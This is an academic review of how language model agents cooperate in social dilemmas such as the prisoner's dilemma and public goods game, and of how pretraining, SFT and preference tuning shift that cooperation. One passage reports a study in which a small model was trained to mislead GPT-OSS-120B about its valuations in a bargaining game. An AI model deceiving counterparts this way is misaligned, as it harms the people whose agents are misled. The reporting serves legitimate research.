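# Robustness and exploitability of trained prosociality in multi-agent language model systems

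## Social dilemmas, language model agents and how they are trained

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model, a neural network that learns to continue text, chooses actions on behalf of a person or a company. Perplexity's shopping assistant makes purchases, and marketplaces are appearing in which agents negotiate on both sides (Affonso, 2026, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*). Developers usually train the underlying models to be helpful and fair, and in many experiments the models cooperate where a player interested only in its own payoff would not. Prosociality is this tendency to choose actions that benefit others but reduce one's own payoff, whatever the motive.

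Suppose a purchasing agent with that training bargains with a supplier's agent whose developer rewarded it only for the price it obtained. If the purchasing agent honestly discloses its budget and concedes whatever looks fair, its owner may overpay. If it trusts nobody, both owners lose deals that would have suited them. Shared resources create the same difficulty. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) cites an episode in which competing crawlers, collecting training data for language models, sent so much traffic to small code-hosting websites that some went down. Each crawler gained by downloading quickly, but none could download from a site that was down.

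Designers of such agents need to know what the cooperation depends on. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) contrasts two possibilities: agents may adjust their cooperation to the risks they face and to what others do, or they may carry fairly fixed defaults from one setting to the next.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of the evidence comes from small games with known payoffs, especially the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect, and each earns points that depend on both choices. The first number in each cell of the payoff table is the row player's points.

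| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defection strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the counterpart does. An agent that defects gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If the counterpart cooperates with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 3*p* for cooperating and 1 + 4*p* for defecting, so defecting yields 1 + *p* more for any *p*.

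A player's best response is the strategy that earns them the most against a given strategy of the others. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which everyone is playing a best response to everyone else. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain 2 points by switching to defection. Yet the players earn 6 points in total when both cooperate and 2 when both defect. A game like this, in which each player gains by not cooperating but all do worse if nobody cooperates than if everybody does, is called a social dilemma.

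The argument assumes that players care only about points. People often depart from its prediction. Affonso cites meta-analyses that found a human cooperation rate of about 37 per cent in one-round prisoner's dilemmas. A language model that sometimes cooperates is therefore doing something people also do, though its reasons may differ from theirs.

### Why repetition can make cooperation pay

When the same players meet repeatedly, a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation in later rounds. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. A player who keeps cooperating earns an expected 3/(1 − δ) points. A player who defects now earns 5 points immediately and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating earns at least as much whenever δ is 1/2 or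 more. With a 99 per cent chance of another round, cooperating earns an expected 300 points and defecting earns 104.

A milder rule than permanent punishment can also sustain cooperation. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the counterpart's previous move. A player facing it could alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Alternating earns more than steady cooperation only if δ is below 2/3.

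Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If one player always defects, the other's best response is still to defect, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *CoopEval* that rational cooperation also requires that the players not know when the repetition will stop. In a game of exactly ten rounds, nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so a payoff-maximizing player defects there. The players then have no future cooperation to protect in round nine, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round back to the first.

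### Games with a shared pool

The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each of *n* players either keeps a unit of money or puts it into a pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor *r* and divides it equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du et al., 2026) uses an example with three players and a factor of 1.8. Each contributed unit returns 0.6 to every player, so the contributor loses 0.4 and the other two gain 1.2 between them. Each player earns 1.8 if all three contribute and 1 if nobody does, but a player who keeps the unit while the other two contribute earns 2.2.

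In a common-pool resource game, players decide how much to take out of a shared resource, such as a fishery or a block of computing time, rather than how much to put in. In one version from the same paper, three players each extract either 1 unit or 1.5, and every unit is worth less as total extraction rises. Each player earns 3.30 points if all three extract 1 unit and 2.70 if all three extract 1.5, but a player who extracts 1.5 while the other two extract 1 earns 4.20. The resource renews fully between rounds in this version, but in others the stock can shrink, and overuse can destroy it.

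### How a language model plays a game

To have a language model play a repeated game, the experimenter describes the payoffs in text, adds a record of earlier rounds, and asks for a choice. The model produces text, a script reads an action from it, and the experimenter adds both players' actions to the record before asking again. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, ran games this way for ten rounds and accepted a single token (a word or piece of a word) as the answer. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout, so it can learn about the other player only from the text in its prompt.

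In one example from Affonso's experiments, the model receives little information. The prompt gives the four payoffs above, the action labels J and F, and the game's length of ten rounds. It then lists six completed rounds, four of mutual cooperation followed by two in which the counterpart defected. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated again, citing the long-run benefit to both players. GPT-5 Nano defected, and its stated reason was that defection was the dominant strategy.

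Researchers use neutral labels such as J and F because the prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, and a model may recognize the game and reproduce a familiar answer. For the same reason, Piche and colleagues removed the game's name from their prompts and called the actions A and B. These changes reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, because a model can still recognize the payoffs.

Other choices in the set-up affect the result. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that the instructions in the prompt heavily influence play. The experimenters tried several versions in a pilot study and kept the most consistent one. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 never cooperated with the other player again after a single defection. When they told the model that the other player sometimes made mistakes, but left the payoffs unchanged, it resumed cooperation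 in round three.

Experimenters also decide how much randomness to allow (a setting called temperature), whether the model writes out its reasoning first, and how many past rounds it sees. They also choose its counterpart. The model plays against copies of itself in self-play, a different model in cross-play, and a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat in some other experiments. A cooperation rate therefore describes how a model behaves under a particular set of these choices.

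### What each stage of training optimizes

Developers build a model of this kind in stages, each with its own objective.

Pretraining produces the base model. The developer trains the network on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters to make each actual next token more probable given the text before it. Formally, training minimizes the sum of −log *p*(next token | preceding text). This objective rewards accurate prediction of whatever the text contains, whether it is a proof that defection dominates or a story in which people keep their promises.

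Demonstration tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), produces the SFT model. The developer collects prompts and responses that show the desired behaviour, then continues training on those responses with essentially the same prediction objective. The model learns to answer as a helpful assistant would, to the extent that the demonstrations capture this.

Preference tuning starts from the SFT model and trains it using judgements of whole responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits a reward model to their comparisons. The developer then trains the language model to increase the expected reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization uses the comparisons without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.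 Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The score can come from a preference model or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The label "preference-tuned" therefore covers models trained for rather different objectives.

None of these objectives, as developers ordinarily apply them, includes the points that a counterpart earns in a game. Piche and colleagues similarly observe that developers train current agents from a single-agent perspective, treating other agents as part of a fixed environment. A model that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma is therefore carrying over behavior from training for other purposes.

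It is hard to tell from finished models which training stage their tendency to cooperate comes from. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did, and he attributes the differences to training pipelines. That is plausible, but comparing developers does not separate the effects of the pretraining text, the demonstrations and the later rewards. Separating them requires comparing successive versions of one model. Liu, Du and colleagues assembled 21 such versions for *COOPSHIFT*: a base, an SFT and a preference-tuned or reward-tuned model from each of seven families.

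### Three questions about a cooperative agent

Discussions of "cooperative" models often conflate whether an agent cooperates, whether its cooperation lasts, and whether a counterpart can exploit it. Four simple strategies in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma show how agents can be alike in one of these respects and differ in another.

| Strategy | Points against a copy of itself | Points against a constant defector |
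|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Cooperate for nine rounds, then defect | 28 | 1 |
| Always defect | 10 | 10 |

Self-play alone cannot distinguish the unconditional cooperator in the top row from tit-for-tat, a conditional cooperator. Against a constant defector, the unconditional cooperator earns nothing, although it could have earned 10 points by always defecting. Tit-for-tat loses one point in the opening round and then defects to protect itself. The strategy that defects in round ten cooperates in 90 per cent of self-play rounds, and an average over all rounds would hide that final defection.

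Evidence on whether models cooperate is mixed. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Affonso tested 25 newer models, whose cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Tewolde and colleagues found that all six recent models they tested consistently defected in one-round dilemmas. These results are compatible because Affonso's prisoner's dilemma had ten rounds, so cooperating in one round could bring a benefit in a later one. A model's cooperation rate should therefore be reported with the game it came from.

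A model that cooperates at first may not keep cooperating, so persistence has to be tested separately. In Affonso's data, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 per cent of the time in round one, stayed above 54 per cent through round nine, and dropped to zero in round ten, the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in that round. Cooperation can also depend on how many past rounds a model is shown. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of GPT-OSS-20B play each other for up to 500 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model cooperated 92.1 per cent of the time when shown the last two rounds and 20.6 per cent when shown the last eighty. Five of the other six models cooperated 100 per cent of the time in that game when shown eighty rounds, but across all four games in the study, a longer record lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations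 of model and game.

One of those five was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family. It steadily cooperated with its own copies in the prisoner's dilemma, at a rate of 100 per cent, but in the public goods game its cooperation fell from 75.4 per cent with two visible rounds to 4.0 per cent with eighty. Piche and colleagues trained a much smaller model to maximize its own reward against GPT-OSS-120B in a bargaining game, and the smaller model learned to mislead it about which player valued the goods more. As the smaller model's reward rose, GPT-OSS-120B's fell. The games differ, and Piche and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B at its low reasoning setting, so the comparison only suggests that a model's cooperation with its own copies does not make it safe against a selfish counterpart.

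In the same bargaining game, Piche and colleagues trained one set of agents to maximize the players' combined reward and another set to maximize their own. The cooperative agents averaged 49.9 points each when paired with one another, and the selfish agents averaged 27.5. When the two kinds met, the selfish agents got 50.6 and the cooperative ones got 17.5, which is less than selfish agents got against each other.

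Whether an agent's cooperation will last, and whether others can exploit it, depends partly on why it cooperates. Three explanations are in play:

- **Noise.** The model tends toward the better-paying action but chooses imperfectly, a pattern that game theorists model as quantal response, so some of its cooperation is error.
- **Concern for others.** The model acts as if it had a stable objective that gives weight to other players' payoffs, or to how payoffs compare.
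- **Response to wording.** The model has learned that certain descriptions call for cooperative answers, and its choice follows the description more than the payoffs.

These explanations can all be partly true of the same model, and a cooperation rate of 40 per cent in a single game is consistent with any of them.

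## How cooperation changes from pretraining to preference training

The belief that preference training makes language models cooperative came from early comparisons between chat models and people. In *Playing games with GPT*, Brookins and DeBacker (2024) had a GPT model play classic strategic games. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, describe the result as human-like cooperation. Brookins and DeBacker attributed this cooperation to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The models in *Nicer Than Humans* cooperated more than people and readily forgave defections.

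The chat models in these comparisons might have cooperated just as much straight after pretraining, before any RLHF. It was reasonable to suspect that RLHF made them cooperate, because people who rate responses tend to prefer helpful and agreeable ones, and a helpful, agreeable player would probably cooperate.

### Three training stages, seven games

In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu and colleagues tested that possibility by giving the same games to 21 models from seven open-weight families, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. One family, for example, runs from the base model Llama 3.1 8B to Tülu 3 SFT and then to Tülu 3 DPO, which was trained with direct preference optimization. Four of the seven final models were trained with that method, two with RLHF, and one, DeepSeekMath, with GRPO on mathematics.

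The models played the public goods and common-pool resource games, along with five others:

- **Donation game.** Three players start with 2 points each and can pay a cost to give a benefit to each of the other two. If the cost and the benefit are both 0.6, everyone earns 2.6 when all donate and 2 when nobody does. A player who keeps the points while the others donate earns 3.2.
- **Volunteer's dilemma.** All three players receive a benefit if at least one of them volunteers, and every volunteer pays a cost.
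- **Assurance game.** Players either take a safe 3 points or join a project that pays slightly more, but only if enough of them join.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two players each claim an amount. Both receive the lower claim, plus a bonus for the lower claimant and minus a penalty for the higher one. In one setting, two claims of 9 pay 9 each, while claims of 8 and 9 pay 9.7 and 6.3.
- **Trust game.** An investor decides whether to hand over 10 points, and two trustees decide whether they would return part of the proceeds.

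Cooperating is sometimes in a player's own interest. Joining is the best response in the assurance game when the others join, and volunteering is the best response in the volunteer's dilemma when nobody else does. The public goods and donation games test prosociality more cleanly, because withholding always earns the player more in a single round.

Liu and colleagues used 84 payoff settings across the seven games. In the one-shot test, a model read the rules and made a single choice, with no mention of earlier or later rounds. The experimenters sampled 20 answers per setting. In the repeated test, copies of one model played each other for 200 rounds, five times per setting. The prompt gave a 99 per cent chance of another round, set long-run payoff as the objective, and showed either the last two or the last forty rounds. The model wrote a rationale before it chose.

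### Base models cooperated most, on average

With forty rounds visible, base models cooperated more on average than SFT or preference-tuned models in all six two-action games. Each table cell gives the cooperation rate in per cent, first at the payoffs most favourable to cooperation and then at the least favourable. The table omits the trust game because its players have different roles.

| Game | Base | SFT | Preference-tuned |
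|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 59.8 → 57.2 | 43.2 → 33.7 | 42.2 → 31.4 |
| Common-pool resource | 68.0 → 65.6 | 31.4 → 27.1 | 23.6 → 19.5 |
| Donation | 54.3 → 54.3 | 15.9 → 13.4 | 11.7 → 8.7 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 80.6 → 70.2 | 51.9 → 42.3 | 46.0 → 33.8 |
| Assurance | 87.2 → 87.3 | 80.8 → 75.0 | 85.2 → 76.4 |

In 66 of the 68 payoff settings across the six two-action games, SFT models cooperated less on average than base models. Preference-tuned models cooperated less than base models in 64. Most of the drop occurs at the SFT stage. At the most favourable payoffs, cooperation in the donation game falls by 38.4 points from base to SFT and by another 4.2 from SFT to preference-tuned. If preference training instilled cooperation, the rate should rise at that last step, but on these averages it rises only in the assurance game.

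Less cooperation also means lower earnings. At the most favourable return in the public goods game, each contributed unit pays 0.8 to every player. In a group of three who contribute with probability *p*, each player earns an average of 1 + 1.4*p* points a round. This average is 1.84 points at the base models' contribution rate and 1.59 at the preference-tuned models' rate.

In the traveler's dilemma, by contrast, SFT and preference-tuned models behaved more cooperatively than base models. They made higher claims, and two players who both claim a high amount do better than two who both claim a low one. On a scale from 0 for the lowest allowed claim to 100 for the highest, claims at the smallest penalty averaged 39.6 for base models, 67.2 for SFT models and 62.6 for preference-tuned models.

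The averages also combine very different results across families. In the public goods game, the overall fall depends on three base models (SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Llama 3.1) that contributed more than 98 per cent of the time at every return. Later training could hardly have raised those rates, and at the most favourable return the final models in these families contributed between 53 and 95 percentage points less often. In the other four families, the average rose from 30.5 per cent for the base models to 53.0 per cent for the preference-tuned models, and contributions rose in three of the four.

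Those three probably had not based their choices on anyone's payoff. SmolLM2's base model contributed at least 99.8 per cent of the time whether a contributed unit returned 0.8 or 0.4 to each player, yet its claims in the traveler's dilemma averaged about 4 on the 100-point scale, close to the minimum. Concern for others would not easily produce both results, but a fixed preference for one answer, such as the first option in the prompt, might.

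The donation game gives firmer evidence of a decline. The preference-tuned model donated less than the base model in six of the seven families at the game's most favourable payoffs. Even without the three families whose base models almost always donated, the average fell from 23.3 to 16.3 per cent.

### Later models respond more to payoffs

Liu and colleagues measured how strongly each model responded to incentives by fitting a straight line to its cooperation rates at four payoff values and calculating how far the line dropped from the most favourable value to the least favourable. In the public goods game, the average drop was 2.9 points for base models, 9.8 for SFT models and 10.5 for preference-tuned models. In the assurance game, the corresponding drops were 0, 7.7 and 12.0 points.

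Tülu 3's base model, for example, contributed about 98 per cent of the time at every return, while its preference-tuned version contributed 45.4 per cent of the time at the highest return and 18.0 per cent at the lowest. Base models that almost always give the same answer can't show much of a drop, so they also widen the average difference in responsiveness. The OLMo family was an exception to the pattern in the volunteer's dilemma, where its base model dropped 48.8 points, compared with about 15 for each of its two successors.

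The games also differ in whose payoff changes. A higher return in the public goods game lowers the contributor's net cost and increases the benefit to everyone else. In the donation game, the experimenters could vary the benefit to others without changing the donor's cost. Donation rates there fell by only 1.8 points for SFT models and 2.3 for preference-tuned models. The models may respond mostly to their own costs, though they donated so rarely that their rates had little room to fall.

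The prospect of future play also matters in some games. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues gave models the same scripted record of past rounds and told them either that this round was the last or that another would follow with 99 per cent probability. In the second case, they also told the models that others would see their action and that the goal was long-run points. This change raised restraint in the common-pool game by 6.2 points for base models, 14.0 for SFT models and 25.1 for preference-tuned models. In the public goods game, it moved the average by less than 4 points at every training stage. Post-training therefore seems to make models more sensitive to incentives overall, but not as consistently as one would expect of a player who had worked out the equilibria.

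### One choice and two hundred rounds give different answers

The evidence better supports the usual premise that preference training increases cooperation when a model makes only one choice. In the one-shot public goods game, preference-tuned models contributed 8.6 points more than SFT models, with a standard deviation of 6.8 across the seven families. In repeated play with forty visible rounds, they contributed 0.8 points less than SFT models.

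| Preference-tuned minus SFT, in points | One-shot | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | +8.6 | −0.8 |
| Common-pool resource | +3.5 | −7.1 |
| Donation | −1.7 | −4.2 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | +2.7 | −7.3 |
| Assurance | +1.9 | +1.6 |

The loss of the public goods advantage is less certain than the averages suggest. The difference shifted by 9.4 points between the two tests, but the standard deviation across the seven families was 20.0, which gives a standard error of about 7.6. The result for the volunteer's dilemma is more convincing because the difference shifted against the preference-tuned model in every family.

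In a repeated game, unlike a single decision, the prompt mentions future rounds and a long-run objective, the model sees what its copies did, and its choices affect what they do next. When the visible record of past rounds grows from two to forty, cooperation generally falls more in post-trained models than in base models.

Comparing preference-tuned models only with SFT models also leaves out how often the base model cooperated. Liu and colleagues give one-shot cooperation rates for all three stages of one model family, Nemotron. Across five games, the base model cooperated 55.4 per cent of the time, the SFT model 39.9 per cent and the RLHF model 55.9 per cent. The increase after RLHF therefore looks more like a recovery from a drop during SFT. A researcher who tested only the SFT and RLHF models would conclude instead that RLHF had taught the model to cooperate.

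### A cooperative tendency inside a base model

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos studied the question by examining a language model's layers, each of which revises a set of internal numbers as the model processes text. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step after each layer, as if that layer were the last. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and tracked the probability of "Cooperate" relative to "Defect", scaled so that the two added up to one.

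In the base model, the probability of cooperating exceeded 0.60 by layer 13 of 32, peaked near 0.99 at layers 27 and 28, and stayed high through the final layer. The tuned model favoured defection for about the first three quarters of its layers. Its probability of cooperating then rose to 0.95, but fell to 0.39 at the final layer. When it played the game with direct answers, the tuned model defected in almost every round.

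Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that instruction tuning restrains a cooperative tendency produced by pretraining. They suggest that this tendency comes from the mostly cooperative tone of human writing, though they call this an interpretation rather than a measured result.

The comparison supports the idea that a base model can lean toward cooperation before anyone trains it to be helpful, but it covers only one pair of models. The base model's curve also comes from an earlier procedure with unseeded random prompts. Under that procedure, the tuned model peaked at about 0.80 instead of 0.95, so the size of the gap is unreliable even if its direction holds. The base model might also be more likely to continue with some other word than with "Cooperate", because the probability of 0.99 is only relative to "Defect". And the tendency may be partly a reaction to the words themselves, since the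 tuned model's late swing disappeared when neutral labels replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect".

Meta trained the tuned version of Llama on both demonstrations and preferences, so the layer reading can't show which introduced the final correction. The seven families in *COOPSHIFT* suggest that demonstrations can produce much of the effect.

### Small models that always cooperate

*M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) provides further evidence against a simple RLHF account. It presents a framework for describing behavioural problems in AI models in the style of clinical case reports. One of its 20 cases is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs and an 85 per cent chance of another round after each one. Two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 95 per cent of the time when they had no strategic instructions. Two copies of Claude Sonnet cooperated in every round.

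Jeong then tested three smaller models, with ten matches each. Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B always cooperated with copies of themselves. Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B both cooperated in only 52.8 per cent of rounds, and in 35.8 per cent one defected while the other cooperated. Jeong concludes that RLHF is not the only source of cooperation, and that cooperation does not simply increase with model size or RLHF intensity.

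The results show that small models can differ widely, but they don't isolate the effect of RLHF. Jeong planned to compare base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model but had not yet done so.

Jeong also calls the cooperation strategically suboptimal because defection is the dominant strategy, which is true of a single round but not of this repeated game. Against a counterpart that punishes defection permanently, a player who always cooperates earns an expected 20 points, while one who defects from the start earns about 10.7. A selfish player could therefore have good reason to cooperate, so a cooperation rate of 100 per cent is weak evidence of prosociality.

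Cooperation fell to about 20 per cent when Jeong told one copy of Haiku to "win first, be aggressive, be decisive" and the other to play a careful defence, although neither instruction mentioned defecting. Any cooperative tendency Haiku had gained from training was therefore a default that a short instruction could reverse.

### Predicting people is a different task from playing

In *Alignment makes language models normative, not descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models as predictors of human play. They concluded that alignment moves models toward how a player should choose and away from how people actually choose. The result is not uniform, and Liu and colleagues note that research of this kind includes one-shot and first-round settings that favour aligned models.

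It would be easy to read this as evidence that alignment makes models more cooperative than people. But a prediction score can't show that. Suppose that people cooperate 37 per cent of the time in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, and that a model predicts cooperation with probability *p*. A common measure of its error is the average log loss:

−0.37 ln *p* − 0.63 ln(1 − *p*)

A model that predicts that people cooperate 37 per cent of the time gets the lowest possible loss, 0.66. One that predicts too little cooperation, 5 per cent, gets 1.14, and one that predicts too much, 95 per cent, gets 1.91. A higher loss after tuning therefore does not show whether the model now expects too much cooperation or too little.

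A tuned model could correctly estimate that 37 per cent of people cooperate and still defect every time it plays. Predicting what people do and choosing a move are more similar tasks for a base model, because its move is a continuation of the text and so resembles a guess about what the player in that text would do next. Comparing a base model's moves with a tuned model's may therefore mean comparing a guess about some player with an answer to an instruction.

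### Developers and generations

Newer commercial models show no common trend in cooperation. In Affonso's ten-round prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent across generations of OpenAI's models but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent across generations of Google's. Both companies use preference training, so its use alone can't explain why the trends differ.

### How far the name "trained prosociality" fits

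The term "trained prosociality" is accurate if "trained" includes pretraining, since several base models already choose the cooperative action very often. It is misleading if it implies that developers start with a selfish model and make it cooperative through preference training. In *COOPSHIFT*, average cooperation in repeated two-action games was lower after post-training, and most of the fall was already present in the SFT models. Preference training can still raise cooperation in particular cases. In the model family that ends with Zephyr, contributions to the public good at the most favourable return rose from 56.8 per cent in the SFT model to 90.6 per cent in the preference-tuned model.

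A model may defect more after demonstration tuning (SFT) because it follows the prompt more closely or understands the payoff rules better. Either change would lower the cooperation rate without changing how the model values other players' payoffs. Demonstrations teach a model to follow instructions, and the prompts in *COOPSHIFT* set long-run payoff as the objective. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos went further and told each player to maximize its own cumulative payoff.

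Released models also differ in many training choices at once, because each developer picks its own demonstrations, preference data and length of training. In the public goods game, differences between family averages account for 90.8 per cent of the variation in the gap between SFT and base models, and differences between payoff settings within a family account for the rest. Seven families are too few to work out which training choices are responsible for the differences between families.

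Evidence on larger models is also limited, because none of the *COOPSHIFT* models exceeds 8 billion parameters. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that three tuned models with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated in every round of the named prisoner's dilemma when they answered directly, unlike the tuned Llama-3-8B. They did not test the base versions of those larger models, so their results do not show how tuning affected cooperation.

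Separating the causes would take a controlled training experiment. A developer could train several copies of one base model on demonstrations that differ only in how often people cooperate, then give each copy the same preference training. A second set of copies could receive identical demonstrations but different preference data. If the copies ranked in the same order on cooperation with and without the instruction to maximize payoff, obedience to that instruction would be unlikely to explain their differences.

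## Telling noise from concern for others

A single cooperation rate could reflect noise, concern for others or a reaction to wording. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing the payoffs, the counterpart or the wording and measuring cooperation again, because each explanation predicts a different result.

### How much cooperation noise can produce

Quantal response is the standard model of noisy choice in games. In the logit version from McKelvey and Palfrey's *Quantal Response Equilibria for Normal Form Games* (1995), a player who expects *C* points from cooperating and *D* points from defecting cooperates with probability

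exp(λ*C*) / [exp(λ*C*) + exp(λ*D*)]

The parameter λ measures how closely choices follow payoffs. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random. As λ grows, mistakes become rarer, and those that reduce the player's payoff more disappear faster.

If the counterpart in a one-round prisoner's dilemma cooperates with probability *q*, defecting pays 1 + *q* points more than cooperating. The probability of cooperating is then

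1 / [1 + exp(λ(1 + *q*))]

Since λ is never negative, the exponential is at least 1, so a selfish player with payoff-sensitive noise cooperates at most half the time, and reaches half only if it ignores the payoffs. At λ = 1, it cooperates 27 per cent of the time with a partner sure to defect and 12 per cent with a partner sure to cooperate. It cooperates less with the cooperator because it gains more by defecting.

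Error alone could explain the human cooperation rate of 37 per cent that Affonso cites. If that rate came from a game with these payoffs, and players correctly expected one another to cooperate that often, λ would be about 0.39. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) lists a cooperation rate of 65 per cent for GPT-3.5 in Brookins and DeBacker's one-round game, which is harder to explain by error alone.

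However, a rate above 50 per cent doesn't establish concern for others. The bound holds only for a single round, because in a repeated game cooperation can bring a selfish player more points later. It also assumes that the counterpart's choice doesn't depend on the player's own. *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) cites work by Meulemans and colleagues in which agents cooperated with similar counterparts in a one-round dilemma. These agents predicted different choices by the counterpart depending on which action they were considering themselves. An agent that expects an exact copy to match its choice compares 3 points for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, so it can cooperate out of self-interest.

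A model may also favour the first option in a list or a familiar word. This bias can look like noise, but it doesn't weaken as mistakes lose the model more payoff, and it can push cooperation above 50 per cent. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the neutral labels "Circle" and "Square", the layer-by-layer readings of Llama-3-8B took one of two shapes, depending on which label came first in the prompt, regardless of the game's structure.

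Sampling temperature differs from the noise in this model. It rescales the scores a language model gives to possible next tokens, and those scores depend on the whole prompt. Lowering the temperature increases cooperation if the cooperative answer has the higher score, whereas raising λ in a one-round dilemma always reduces it. In one version of the repeated game, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that Llama-3-8B cooperated 51 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.7 and 100 per cent when it always gave its most probable answer.

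Teo (2026) calls temperature "decision noise" in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. Across 360 combinations of settings for the Qwen 2.5 family, higher temperatures spread first-round contributions to a public good more widely around a single typical value. This shows that temperature makes answers more variable, but not that errors with large payoff losses become rarer than errors with small ones.

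### Two forms of concern for others

Suppose an agent values each of its counterpart's points at *a* of its own. Cooperating costs the agent 1 + *q* points and gives the counterpart 4 − *q* more, so the agent cooperates if

*a*(4 − *q*) > 1 + *q*

If the counterpart is certain to defect, an agent that cooperates gives up 1 point and raises the counterpart's payoff from 1 to 5, so it will cooperate if *a* is above 1/4. If the counterpart is certain to cooperate, the agent gives up 2 points and raises the counterpart's payoff from 0 to 3, so *a* must exceed 2/3. An agent with *a* = 1/2 therefore cooperates with defectors and defects on cooperators, because it gives up less to help a defector and the defector gains more.

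Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a different objective, in which a player dislikes unequal payoffs. The player's utility is

own points − α × (points behind the other) − β × (points ahead of the other)

Here α is often called the envy weight and β the guilt weight. Against a defector, cooperating gives a utility of −5α and defecting gives 1, so the agent never cooperates. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives 3 and defecting gives 5 − 5β, so the agent cooperates if β exceeds 2/5.

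| Player | Against a certain defector | Against a certain cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Defects | Defects |
| Altruistic, *a* = 1/2 | Cooperates | Defects |
| Altruistic, *a* = 3/4 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Averse to inequality, β = 3/5 | Defects | Cooperates |

Who can exploit the agent therefore depends on the form of its preference. In a series of one-round games, a constant defector earns 5 points per game from either altruist, but only 1 from an inequity-averse agent that expects it to defect. To earn 5 from that agent, a counterpart must first convince it that cooperation is likely. With α and β both at 3/5, the agent cooperates only if it thinks the chance that its counterpart will cooperate is above 80 per cent.

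Real choices may combine a preference with noise, in which case the cooperation rate in a single game isn't enough to identify either. At *q* = 0.37, a selfish player with λ = 0.39 cooperates 37 per cent of the time. So does an altruist with *a* = 1/4 and λ = 1.15, who cares more about the other player and makes fewer errors.

### How experiments with people separated them

In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, Andreoni (1995) tried to remove the reasons for kindness and see how much cooperation was left. In the ordinary public goods game, subjects earned money according to their points. In a second condition, they earned money according to their rank within the group, and the total prize money was fixed. Contributing still lowered the contributor's points and raised everyone else's, but it could no longer increase the group's total earnings. Andreoni attributed the contributions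 in this condition to confusion.

Subjects in a third condition saw their ranks but still earned money based on their points, which helped separate the effect of seeing a ranking from the effect of being paid by rank. Andreoni estimated that about half of all cooperation came from people who understood they could free-ride but contributed anyway out of some form of kindness.

Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private Costs and Public Benefits*, varied two returns separately in a series of one-round public goods games. Suppose each contributed unit returns *r* to the contributor and *s* to each of the other *n* − 1 players. With altruism and logit noise, the probability of contributing rises with

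λ[*a*(*n* − 1)*s* − (1 − *r*)]

If *a* is zero, *s* and *n* drop out, so a selfish player makes just as many mistakes whether a contribution helps others a little or a lot. Contributions in the experiment generally rose with both the return to others and the size of the group, and fitting the data required both altruism and noise in the model.

The second design works for language models with almost no changes, because an experimenter can put any payoffs in the prompt. Liu and colleagues' donation game uses this design, and its post-trained models responded only slightly to the payoffs, which gives little sign that they put weight on what others receive.

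Andreoni's design is harder to apply to language models. A model receives no money, so the experimenter can only tell it that its rank now matters, which changes the stated goal and adds competitive language to the prompt. Testing understanding directly is easier. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) required models to calculate both players' earnings in a bargaining game before they analysed the models' choices, and some models failed. A model that passes can do the calculation when asked, but it may still choose without using the result.

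### What fitted choice rules show

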